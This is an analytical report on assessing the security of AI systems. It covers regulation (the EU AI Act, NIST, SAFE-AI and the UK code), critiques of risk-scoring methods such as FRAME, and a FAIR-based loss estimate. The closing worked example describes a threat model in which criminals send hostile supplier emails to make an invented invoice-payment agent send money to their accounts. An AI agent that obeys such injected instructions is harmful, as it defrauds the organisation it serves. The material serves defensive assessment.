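The British figures on damage have the same problem. Among businesses that had a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, but the most expensive 5 percent of cases cost £4,000 or more. DSIT adds that very costly cyber crimes are rare and hard to measure in a survey of this size. The typical loss is therefore a poor guide to the worst loss, even for ordinary cyber attacks.

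Survey results also depend on who agrees to take part. In Grosse and colleagues' first survey, nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they knew too little, had not come across the topic or thought it irrelevant to their field. Another declined because of confidentiality. Attacks tend to look more common when people who are unfamiliar with the topic or think it irrelevant drop out, but refusals over confidentiality may hide attacks. Nobody knows how many others ignored the invitation, or why.

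Finally, respondents can't report attacks they didn't notice. In their second survey, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers clustered around 50 and spread evenly on both sides, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to use.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that a share a of respondents has been attacked, that a share s of those noticed, and that a share f of the others mistakenly report an attack. Then

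share reporting an attack = a × s + (1 − a) × f.

If f is 14 percent, about 17 percent of respondents will report an attack whether 3 percent have been attacked and all of them noticed, or half have been attacked and only one in five noticed. Readers can't tell from the survey result alone which is the case.

Researchers can find false reports more easily if they ask for a description of each attack, as Grosse and colleagues did. To estimate s, an organisation has to test its own staff, for instance by having authorised testers attack without warning and counting how many attacks the staff notice.

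## What laws and standards require organisations to assess

Many organisations still have no process for assessing the security of their AI systems, and few laws require one. Regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, as Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, while the European Union chose binding rules.

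### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act came into force in August 2024. Its main security duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is systems for uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, assessing credit and supporting law enforcement. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to withstand outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but an outsider who redirects an agent is clearly altering its use. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, so the article sets no maximum attack success rate.

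Article 9 requires a provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them and reduce them to an acceptable level. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so the assessment has to cover both. The provider doesn't have to assess ease of attack separately, but can hardly estimate the probability of harm from an attack without considering it. Purely financial losses are largely outside this duty, so a company that assessed only what Article 9 requires could overlook the theft of its own model.

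The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to test the system before selling it or putting it into service. The provider sets the metrics and thresholds in advance. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the provider can't lawfully sell or deploy the system. But the provider doesn't have to consider whether a method without AI would work.

Most of these duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is a "deployer" and doesn't have to repeat the provider's security tests. Some deployers, including public bodies and banks that score people's credit, must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. That assessment covers harm to people but doesn't require an estimate of how easily someone could attack the system as the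 deployer has set it up. This gap is significant because the permissions a deployer gives an agent can determine the worst loss from an attack.

### Later dates and other routes

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the listed uses and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The amendment gives two main reasons for the delay: the supporting standards were late, and so were the national authorities that will enforce the rules. It also cites the risk that starting on time would significantly increase costs.

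The Omnibus did not change the security requirements of Articles 9 and 15, but it gave some providers other ways to meet them. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, a high-risk AI system that met that Act's requirements already counted as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The Omnibus adds this rule to the AI Act. It also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product law protects people well enough to replace parts of the AI Act's requirements. Machinery moves to its own rules, which must reflect the AI Act's requirements by August 2028.

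Systems already on the market are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company first sells a program for screening job applicants in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers for years without meeting Article 15, while a competitor that launches a similar program in January 2028 has to comply from the start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

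### The unfinished standard

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of security, and a technical standard is supposed to spell out what that means in practice. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write it. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, the standard is called harmonised, and regulators presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers.

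The cybersecurity standard is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), dated May 2026, carries a warning that it is not yet a European Standard. The catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists it as not harmonised. DIN, Germany's standards body, took public comments until 15 July on its edition of the same draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

The draft comes closer than the Act to Comiter's two questions. It has the provider describe the system's circumstances, identify weaknesses and threats, determine the risks, choose measures and then test the result. Separate clauses cover accepting risk, the criteria for passing, and what testers should assume about the attacker's knowledge. The draft also covers threats to generative AI and defines direct and indirect prompt injection.

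The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", the narrow notion that Gilmer and colleagues criticised. Its definition of model evasion is broader and covers any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A provider whose tests followed the narrower definition could miss the crude tricks that phishers use.

If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft lets the provider use another and justify the choice in writing. It leaves overall risk management to a companion standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which was at the same stage in May 2026. A provider planning for December 2027 therefore has an outline of the assessment but no final text to follow.

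### American frameworks

In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is voluntary but covers more of Comiter's test than the EU Act does. Its Measure 2.7 recommends that organisations evaluate and document a system's security and resilience. Other items recommend determining the likelihood and size of each impact, deciding whether development or deployment should proceed, and considering workable alternatives without AI. The EU Act doesn't tell organisations to consider such alternatives. The NIST framework doesn't prescribe a way to measure ease of attack.

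In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of a more specialised document, the Cyber AI Profile. It applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first of these concerns attacks on an organisation's own models. The general framework already includes recording how likely a threat is to exploit a weakness and what the impact would be. The profile is also voluntary, and it helps an organisation set security priorities rather than decide whether to use AI.

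MITRE, which maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks, wrote *SAFE-AI* for people who already assess government computer systems. In it, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) explain that US federal agencies generally follow NIST's older Risk Management Framework, a seven-step process for any information system. When they wrote, NIST had not revised its catalogue of security controls, such as limits on who can access data, to cover AI. They warn that assessors who rely on criteria for ordinary software may miss threats specific to AI.

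SAFE-AI divides a system into four parts: the operating environment, software platform, model and data. For each threat, it identifies the parts affected and the controls from NIST's catalogue that could help. It gives assessors interview questions with example answers, and discusses the risk that would remain. In the preparation step, it advises agencies to bring in AI experts and reconsider how much AI-related risk they will tolerate.

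SAFE-AI changes three of the seven steps: preparing, selecting controls and assessing them. It doesn't change the authorisation step, in which a senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and the system may operate. An agency that follows SAFE-AI can therefore still refuse to deploy a system, but the guidance doesn't specify what finding should lead to a refusal. SAFE-AI presents MITRE's views rather than official government policy, so agencies don't have to use it.

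### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The British government published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. Under the code, an organisation deciding whether to create an AI system should document the need for it and the security risks. Developers and operators should then model threats, including attacks such as poisoning, and test the system before deployment. The code has no scale for ease of attack, likelihood or damage, and it lets the organisation decide how much risk to accept.

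ETSI, a European standards body, developed the code into a standard. Slovenia published its national edition of ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026) in January. The standard isn't meant for academics who build systems only for research and won't deploy them. Following it doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the EU Act, because it isn't one of that Act's harmonised standards. A customer can still make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

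| Instrument | Ease of attack | Likelihood and consequences | Before deployment? | Can it end in no deployment? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only as part of the probability of harm | Yes, for health, safety and rights | Yes | Yes | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Through a security evaluation | Yes | Yes, and during use | Yes | No |
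| NIST Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Through threats and weaknesses | Yes | At any stage | Not its purpose | No |
| SAFE-AI | Through threats and controls | Through the agency's risk assessment | Yes | Through NIST's authorisation step | No |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Through threat modelling and tests | Through risk management, with no set scale | Yes | Left to the organisation | No |
| Comiter's proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For government and high-risk uses |

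### How much of Comiter's proposal exists

Comiter's Belfer Center report proposed making compliance mandatory for government uses of AI and for companies that sell AI to the government. An agency could apply for a waiver if a successful attack would have no effect. The Department of Justice could make compliance a condition of its grants to police forces. In the private sector, the rules would cover only uses where an attack would have severe consequences for society or public safety, to avoid holding back innovation elsewhere.

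The EU has adopted the general idea of binding duties for high-risk uses and few duties for the rest, but it chose different uses. The AI Act doesn't apply to military systems, so it wouldn't cover Comiter's aircraft classifier. It doesn't list his content filter as a high-risk use, although another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess their risks. Road vehicles have their own legislation, which is due to add similar requirements later. Article 15 therefore doesn't directly protect any of the three systems that Comiter used to explain the danger.

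His proposal to test systems already in use has been only partly adopted, since the EU's 2030 deadline covers public authorities but private companies have no equivalent deadline. In the United States and Britain, the AI-specific documents described here remain voluntary, and none makes an attack assessment a general condition of selling AI to the government.

None of these laws and standards adopts Comiter's good-faith rule, under which regulators may be more lenient after an attack if the organisation honestly tried to carry out the suitability test. The closest equivalent is in the AI Act's rules on fines, which require authorities to consider whether a breach was deliberate or negligent and what protective measures the organisation had taken. A careful assessment could therefore reduce a fine. It could also show that there was no breach, because Article 15 requires appropriate resilience,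 not perfect security.

A good-faith rule would give organisations a reason to do the test, but also a reason to record a favourable answer. An assessor who writes that an attack would be easy creates evidence against the organisation if it deploys the system anyway. Regulators could reduce this problem by giving credit only to organisations that name an attacker, report failed defences and explain their final decision.

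### Should assessment be compulsory?

Comiter argues that leaders may overestimate what AI can do and replace people with it too early, to save money or appear modern. Leaders who don't know about the possible attacks can't properly weigh the drawbacks against the benefits. He adds that some industries have already disregarded other cyber risks, which is a reason not to leave the matter to them.

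The case for mandatory assessment is strongest for systems where other people bear the loss from an attack, as may have happened in the Chinese tax fraud. An organisation that counts only its own losses has too little reason to assess such a system, and a voluntary framework doesn't change that.

The main argument against these requirements is the burden of complying with them. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities made the AI Act more burdensome to comply with than expected. Comiter also expected companies to object to the burden or deny that their uses were high-risk. He thought it would be difficult in practice to write rules for both start-ups and large corporations while the technology was changing quickly. Security can also conflict with other public goals. Publishing a model and its data helps outsiders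 check it for bias but also helps attackers, so Comiter suggested letting a trusted third party audit the system in private.

Compulsory assessments can also become box-ticking. Kressel and colleagues warn that assessors used to ordinary software may overlook attacks on AI. Such an assessor could complete every form correctly without asking whether an outsider can alter the training data. SAFE-AI's interview questions should help, but a supplier can prepare good answers to them without making its system harder to attack.

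The lack of an agreed way to measure robustness makes that problem worse. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that satisfactory ones do not yet exist. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the difficulties of putting the article into practice. Until a standard sets a method, two providers can test the same agent and reach opposite conclusions. One might require that fewer than 1 percent of single attempts succeed, and the other that fewer than 1 percent of attackers succeed within 100 attempts. An agent could easily pass the first test and still fail the second by a wide margin.

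This is a good reason to be cautious about a compulsory pass mark, but a weaker objection to compulsory assessment. A regulator could require organisations to describe the attacker and report the number of attempts, the result and the estimated loss, without setting an acceptable figure for any of them. Auditors could then see which test the provider had chosen, and a buyer could ask for the other test.

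## Scoring methods and how well they have been tested

Without an agreed way to measure robustness, an organisation can use the scoring methods that researchers have proposed. These methods combine answers about ease of attack and damage into one number, a step that Comiter did not specify. The number helps only if attacks with high scores succeed more often or cause more harm than attacks with low scores, even if it looks more objective than a written judgment.

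### From a questionnaire to a score

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes one of the most detailed methods, designed at Ben-Gurion University in Israel for people who know their own system well but know little about attacks on machine learning. The user picks one attacker, such as an employee or a customer, and answers 33 questions, which ChatGPT rewords to suit the system. Eleven are about how severe various consequences would be, 18 are about security, such as how easily this attacker could alter the training data, and four are about the model and its data. FRAME converts the answers on severity and security into numbers between 0 and 1.

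The researchers drew up a list of attacks, with help from experts, and noted the conditions that each attack depends on. FRAME multiplies the scores for those conditions:

feasibility = condition 1 × condition 2 × condition 3 × …

FRAME calculates an attack's feasibility by multiplying the scores of the conditions it depends on. Two conditions that each score 0.8 give a feasibility of 0.64, and six give 0.26. FRAME does this calculation separately for digital and physical attacks. It then takes logarithms, so that very high values don't dominate, and rescales the results so that the easiest attack on the system gets 1 and the hardest gets 0.

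The rescaled figures can't show whether the system as a whole is easy to attack, or easier to attack than an alternative. Suppose three attacks have feasibilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005. They are equal steps apart on a logarithmic scale, so they become 1, 0.5 and 0. If the organisation makes every attack ten times less feasible, the rescaled figures stay the same. The rescaling also gives the hardest attack a risk score of zero unless it has a physical route, even if the attack is quite feasible and would do great harm.

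FRAME also factors in the attack's success rate, which it estimates from academic papers published since 2010. It searches for published attacks that match both the attack and the system. If it finds none, it loosens the criteria in steps and gives closer matches more weight. For example, if the closer matches average 40 percent with a weight of 3, and the looser ones average 80 percent with a weight of 1, the estimate is 50 percent.

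Shapira and colleagues used ChatGPT to extract the details from the papers. They checked 50 of the records by hand and rated their accuracy at 0.8 on average, so an assessor should expect some errors in the data behind a score. More than half of the papers concern computer vision, so there are fewer close matches for a system that processes text or network traffic. Even a correct record can mislead, because an attack may be less effective on a commercial product than in the original study. When Wang and colleagues tried sticker attacks on commercial cars, the attacks worked far less often than the original papers had reported.

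FRAME multiplies the rescaled feasibility by the success rate to get a likelihood for the digital route and another for the physical route. It combines the two into the chance that at least one works. The final score runs from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × likelihood × impact.

### An impact formula that runs backwards

Suppose an attack has a rescaled feasibility of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.7. It has no physical route, so its likelihood is 0.56. The attack would have two harmful consequences, and the user has scored their severity at 0.5 and 0.4. Shapira and colleagues print this formula:

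impact = (1 − severity 1) × (1 − severity 2) × …

The impact is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, and the score is 1.7. But with this formula, the impact falls as the severity rises. According to the paper, impact increases with both the number of consequences and their severity. Subtracting the product from 1 would match that description and give an impact of 0.7 and a score of 3.9.

| Severity of the two consequences | Score with the printed formula | Score with one minus the product |
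|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 |

This may be only a misprint, and the software may use the right formula. The paper's online listing shows a single submission by Shapira and colleagues, dated 24 August 2025, and no correction. Anyone who implements the method from the paper should check that raising the severity also raises the score.

FRAME also overstates how much a defence helps, because it counts the attack's failures twice. If retraining the model on adversarial examples cuts an attack's success rate to 30 percent, FRAME multiplies the old score by 0.3, even though that score already includes the old success rate. In the example above, replacing the old rate of 0.7 with 0.3 would lower the score from 3.9 to 1.7, but FRAME's adjustment lowers it to 1.2.

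### Agreement is not prediction

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems from different organisations, including a malware filter for email and a controller for satellite beams. Developers and researchers who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire, then said whether they agreed that the five attacks FRAME ranked highest were the most significant risks. Three experts on adversarial machine learning also reviewed the results and rated the accuracy of the rankings at 9 out of 10 on average.

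One of the six systems ranks product reviews for an online shop. The chosen attacker could pose as a buyer and post reviews. FRAME gave its highest score, 5.98, to an attack that submits many versions of a review and watches where each one appears. Building a practice model from public reviews came second, with 5.59. Two attacks that slow the system down and one that copies the model all scored below 3. The owners agreed with this order because false rankings would damage the shop's credibility, while users or administrators would soon notice delays.

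People familiar with the systems found the rankings sensible, but the evaluation didn't compare the rankings with the results of any attacks, so it doesn't show that the top-ranked attacks are the most likely to succeed. The owners' agreement may also be partly circular. If their input to FRAME described wrong outputs as very serious, it is unsurprising that attacks causing wrong outputs ranked first and that the owners approved.

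The experts saw the ranking before they judged it, which may have swayed them. They discussed each system and answered as a group, so their marks aren't three independent opinions. They also had no simpler method to compare with FRAME. Trial-and-error evasion was among the top threats for nearly every system, so a fixed list with that attack at the top might have received similar marks.

The experts found that the questionnaire lacks a question about how many queries an attack needs. An attack that takes six queries and one that takes two million can therefore get the same feasibility score, although monitoring would be much more likely to catch the second.

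FRAME's lack of any measure of motive matters more for assessing damage. The user names an attacker, but none of the 33 questions covers what that attacker would gain. FRAME's "likelihood" is therefore closer to the chance that an attempt succeeds than to the chance that anyone makes one. A film recommender and a fraud detector could get the same likelihood even though only the fraud detector is worth attacking.

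Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, put attackers' motivation first among the things an organisation should find out, with examples ranging from financial gain to revenge. But their scores are calculated from the importance of the organisation's tasks and assets and the quality of its protections. An assessor using either method would have to consider motive separately.

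### Scores that rest on judgment

Kalin, Noever and colleagues (2021), in *A Modified Drake Equation for Assessing Adversarial Risk to Machine Learning Models*, borrowed their method from astronomy. The Drake equation estimates the number of alien civilisations capable of using radio by multiplying a series of uncertain factors. Their version estimates N, the number of successful attacks on a model:

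N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the size of the organisation behind the model, and f_p is how openly it has published the model. The next three factors are the model's size (n_e), its performance relative to the best available (f_l), and the quality of its training data and checks (f_i). The last two are the share of queries that return a usable answer (f_c) and the years the model has been public (L). For T5, Google's language model, multiplying these factors gives 9 × 1 × 0.8 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 14.4 successful attacks.

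The 9 is the number of authors credited with T5, used as a proxy for the organisation's size because the number of employees can be hard to find. With a tenth author, the estimate would have been 16. Larger and more varied training data also raises the estimate, although Kalin and colleagues list varied data among the defences. They don't compare N with a count of real attacks, and they ask how to quantify the factors and what to do if these are correlated. In their figures, openness and the share of usable answers are almost perfectly correlated. They present the equation as a heuristic. N is not a forecast, but the equation's list of factors may help an assessor think of things to check.

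In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) gathered expert judgments more systematically. They asked eight experts to compare conditions two at a time, judging, for instance, whether an attacker would find it harder to obtain similar data or to manipulate a sensor. They converted the answers into weights and used these to calculate a severity score for each attack. The experts' agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.6 counts as strong.

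The attacks rated most severe were copying a model through queries and two kinds of black-box evasion, all of which require little of the attacker. Poisoning scored low because the attacker needs write access to the training data. Two years later, Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could poison some public datasets cheaply. Experts can therefore agree closely on a judgment that new research soon makes doubtful, and an organisation that trains on public data shouldn't rely on the low score for poisoning.

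A general severity score also can't show which attacks are possible on a particular network, so Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, a free program that produces attack graphs. An attack graph shows the chains of steps an attacker could take to reach a goal and the conditions for each step. They demonstrated the extended version on a simplified company network with two routes to fooling a model. In one, the attacker poses as a customer and sends queries until an altered input works. In the other, the attacker exploits flaws in the web server and the database, then poisons the training data.

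They calculated the risk of each route by multiplying the chances of the steps by the impact:

first route: 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.20

second route: 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.10.

The company should therefore start by blocking the first route, even though poisoning would have more impact. The graph also shows that repairing the web server would close the second route without changing the model, a fix that could not be found by testing the model alone.

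The numbers are less reliable than the graph. The values 0.71, 0.61 and 0.35 come from an old version of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for rating software flaws. They are scores for how complex a flaw is to exploit, not measured success rates. The paper is also inconsistent about how to apply them to attacks on machine learning. Its formula gives 0.35 to attacks that perform well and 0.71 to those that perform badly, while its example does the reverse. The example makes more sense, but following the formula would raise the second route's risk to 0.20, the same as the first route's.

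OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is developing a CVSS-based score for AI agents called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). According to the security company Spektion, AIVSS combines a published flaw's score under the current version of CVSS with a risk score for the agent, a threat multiplier and a factor for defences. The score is meant to reflect what the agent can do and reach in a particular setting. AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) lists autonomy, use of tools and unpredictable behaviour among the things AIVSS takes into account.

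OWASP presented a draft of AIVSS in November 2025 and expected to release version 1.0 in 2026. The project reached version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and Spektion still listed that as the current version in mid-2026. AIVSS sensibly takes the agent's permissions into account, but its calculation starts from a published flaw. This doesn't suit a model's general susceptibility to prompt injection, which may not appear in any list of flaws. An assessor who uses AIVSS should record the version, because the formula may still change.

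### Estimating a probability instead

Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, tried to estimate a probability that an organisation could measure. They work for neurocat, a company in Berlin. In their approach, an attack does damage if it fools the model and nobody notices:

chance of damage = chance of success × chance that a successful attack goes unnoticed.

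Suppose a person also checks a content filter's decisions. The tester runs several attacks on each test picture and keeps the smallest change that fools the model. A separate test measures how often people miss changes of each size. With four test pictures, people might miss the change 90 percent of the time for the first, 50 percent for the second and 10 percent for the third, while the fourth resists every attack. The estimated chance of damage is then the average of 90, 50, 10 and 0, or 37.5 percent.

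Testing how noticeable changes are to people is the slow part, but Klemenc and Trittenbach argue that an organisation needs to do it only once for each application and can reuse the results for every model it considers. Reusing them works only if the size of a change determines how noticeable it is.

The comparison covers four classifiers tested on 200 CIFAR-10 images. The middle columns of the table show how many images an attacker could get misclassified by changing each pixel by at most 2 or 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

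| Model | Up to 2 steps | Up to 8 steps | Estimated chance of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Engstrom-Robust | 16% | 48% | 0.44 |
| Rice-Overfit | 20% | 42% | 0.43 |
| Carmon-Semi | 13% | 33% | 0.33 |

The same models rank best and worst in every column. The order of the two in between depends on the limit, which is why Klemenc and Trittenbach wanted a measure that doesn't need one. On their measure, the two differ by 0.01, which is probably too little to matter with 200 pictures.

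No people checked the pictures, so the researchers used the average sensitivity of the four models in place of detection rates. The figures in the last column are therefore not real probabilities of damage, and they depend on which models are compared. Adding a fifth, very fragile model would lower the estimates for the other four, because the method would then treat changes of every size as easier to notice. An organisation can use such figures to choose between models, but it needs to test its own checkers to estimate a probability of damage.

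Even with real detection rates, the estimate takes an attack as given and treats the damage as constant. It also applies only when attackers need to keep their changes small, an assumption that Gilmer and colleagues had already criticised.

An earlier framework from neurocat and Volkswagen, described in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues, 2020), does include how often each situation arises. It weights the damage in each situation by the probability of that situation. One example is a self-driving car in a city with regular fog and rain, where there is a 0.1 percent chance that an attacker has altered one of the street signs. This method is closer to what an assessor needs, but someone still has to supply probabilities such as the 0.1 percent. *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues,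 2026) also starts from likelihoods and ranges of impact, and simulates a spread of possible losses instead of producing a single score.

### The trouble with multiplying ratings

FRAME, like many risk scores, turns answers such as "easy" or "high" into numbers and multiplies them. These ratings are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not the distances between steps, yet multiplication treats those distances as known. "High" damage is worse than "medium" damage, for example, but it could be twice or a thousand times as bad.

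Suppose a scale assigns 0.2 to "very low", 0.4 to "low", 0.6 to "medium", 0.8 to "high" and 1 to "very high", and an attack's score is its likelihood multiplied by its damage. Attack A has low likelihood and very high damage, so it scores 0.40. Attack B is medium on both and scores 0.36, so A looks worse. If the scale's designer had set "low" at 0.3 instead, A would score 0.30 and B would look worse. Both scales keep the five ratings in the same order, and no one can tell from the user's answers which scale is right.

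Broad categories also hide large differences. If "low" covers every chance below 10 percent, an attack that works 9 percent of the time gets the same rating as one that works once in 10,000 attempts, although the first is 900 times as likely to succeed.

Overlapping questions distort the result further. FRAME has one question about how easily the attacker could learn what data trained the model and another about how easily they could find similar data, but some attackers who can do one can also do the other. If two conditions each hold half the time and always hold together, the chance of both is 50 percent, but multiplying gives 25 percent. Splitting one question into two can therefore make an attack look harder even though the system hasn't changed.

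These faults do limited harm when an organisation uses the scores to decide which attacks to test first, because the tests can correct a wrong order. They are more serious when the organisation is deciding whether to deploy the system. It can't work out from a score of 3.9 out of 10 how often an attack would succeed or how much it would lose, so it can't weigh the score against the system's benefits.

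### What a real validation would need

To test a scoring method, its developers would have to record the scores first and then ask testers who hadn't seen them to attack the systems. The testers would need the same access as was assumed in the questionnaire. They would also have to try low-scoring attacks, because they would miss a serious attack ranked tenth if they tried only the top five.

If a method produces probabilities, the developers can check them against the results. A standard way is to average the squared errors of the forecasts, with a lower average being better. Suppose FRAME gives each of ten attacks a likelihood of 0.56, and two succeed. Treated as a forecast, 0.56 has an average squared error of 0.29, while a forecast of 0.2 for every attack would have had 0.16. This would show that FRAME had overestimated the danger, which the experts' ratings could not show.

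The developers would also need to compare the method with something simpler, such as an expert's quick ranking. If that ranking predicted the results just as well, the questionnaire would add little. Several people should also score the same system separately. If one arrives at 3.9 and another at 7, the score depends too much on who fills in the form. Bitton and colleagues measured agreement on their weights, but two assessors could use the same weights and still describe a system differently.

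Developers would have to follow deployed systems for years to test predictions about how often people will attack them. If one system in 20 suffered a detected attack each year, following 100 systems for two years would yield about ten attacks, barely enough to tell whether high-scoring systems attract more. Incident databases can't replace such a study, because they don't list the systems that nobody attacked.

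## Estimating expected loss: a worked assessment

An organisation can estimate its losses in money instead of scoring attacks. The best-known method is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). According to *Modelling cyber risk*, banks use it more than any other approach to quantify cyber threats.

### How FAIR works

The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, an industry standard, defines risk as the probable frequency and probable size of future losses. The standard splits the frequency into the number of attempts in a period and the chance that each attempt causes a loss. Multiplying these two numbers by the average loss per successful attempt gives the expected loss for that period.

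An analyst can break both factors down further. The number of attempts depends on how often attackers come across the system and how likely they are to act when they do. The chance of success depends on whether the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defences, and FAIR measures both as percentiles of the population of attackers. The Open Group advises analysts to break a factor down only if they have better data on its parts. An organisation that has tested its own model can therefore use the measured success rate instead of guessing at percentiles.

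The loss includes direct costs, such as stolen money and staff time, and the costs that follow when regulators, customers or others react. FAIR counts only losses to the organisation accountable for the system. Harm to anyone else counts only if it costs the organisation money, for example through a lawsuit.

Analysts give each factor as a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the true value. To check a range, they imagine choosing between two bets with the same prize. One pays if the true value falls inside the range, and the other pays if they spin a wheel that has a 90 percent chance of winning and it wins. Analysts who prefer the wheel have made their range too narrow. A computer then draws values from the ranges thousands of times, as in adversarial risk analysis, and the results show how likely different yearly losses are.

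The FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, has published several guides to using it for AI. Lebo's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* sets out five steps for generative AI. The institute's *Navigating the New Frontier* names prompt injection as a threat to companies that use other firms' AI products. In 2023, two Dropbox analysts reported that FAIR's existing principles worked for AI risks (FAIR Institute's *The Good News on AI Risk*).

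Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, gives a numerical example in which criminals poison the data behind a system that ranks people, so that it favours men over women. Enríquez assumes one to ten attempts a year, a direct loss of $1,000 to $8,000 each time, and a 60 to 100 percent chance of fines of $4,000 to $14,000. Over 1,000 simulated years, the average annual loss was $55,884, and the middle 80 percent of results ran from $30,743 to $87,879. The inputs are illustrative rather than taken from a company's records. Enríquez also rates the attackers as so much stronger than the defences that about 99 percent of attempts would succeed, so the example hardly tests how ease of attack affects the loss.

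Some practitioners distrust such estimates. *Modelling cyber risk* quotes Rohan Amin, chief information security officer at JP Morgan, who called modelling the loss from a particular cyber event "at best, a guess". *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026) objects that FAIR leaves out anything that analysts can't convert into money. Giving wide ranges and writing down assumptions partly answers Amin's criticism, but the estimate still omits harms such as lost privacy, so an organisation has to consider them separately.

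### An invented payment agent

Suppose a manufacturer wants an AI agent to read its suppliers' emails, match invoices to orders and prepare payments. Clerks do this work now. The company could let the agent send payments by itself, or require a person to approve every payment above $1,000. The company and its figures are invented.

For the threat model, Breier and colleagues suggest asking about the attacker's motive, goal, skill and equipment. This attacker is a criminal outside the company who wants money. They know the names of some suppliers and may know that the company uses an agent, but they haven't seen the agent's instructions or the model's parameters. They can send emails and attachments, perhaps from a supplier's hijacked account, but they can't change the payment software. An attack succeeds only if money reaches an account the attacker controls, so a payment the bank blocks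 doesn't count, even if the attacker fooled the model.

A dishonest employee would have different access and would try less often, so the company should estimate that risk separately. It should do the same for an attacker who wants the suppliers' data.

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile emails in a year | 50 | 500 |
| Chance that each succeeds | 0.1% | 2% |
| Loss from one success (average $20,000) | $10,000 | $110,000 |

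The expected loss depends on the average loss per success, so the two extremes are

lowest: 50 × 0.001 × $20,000 = $1,000 a year

highest: 500 × 0.02 × $20,000 = $200,000 a year.

The count and the success rate have to use the same unit. Here each email is one attempt. If the company multiplied the number of emails by a published success rate for 15 attempts, it would overstate the loss.

Both factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If they vary independently, as FAIR assumes, and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent range for the expected loss is only about $2,100 to $94,000. But criminals who hear that an agent is easy to fool may send it more emails, making the two high values more likely to occur together. The company therefore shouldn't dismiss the $200,000 figure.

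### Which estimate to improve first

The high estimate of the success rate is 20 times the low one, compared with ten times for the number of attempts, so measuring the success rate would narrow the range of expected loss most. If the company knew that the rate was 0.5 percent, the expected loss would be between $5,000 and $50,000. If it knew instead that it would receive 200 hostile emails, the range would be $4,000 to $80,000.

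Authorised testers could measure the success rate by attacking the agent with the company's instructions and tools in place. If ten of 2,000 attacks succeeded, the true rate would probably lie between 0.24 and 0.92 percent. This estimate holds only if the attacks differ from one another and resemble what criminals would send.

To estimate the number of attempts, the company could run the agent for three months without letting it send any payments. If staff found 40 hostile emails in that time, the yearly number would probably lie between 115 and 220, plus any they failed to recognise. Together, the two measurements would narrow the estimate of expected loss to between about $5,500 and $40,000.

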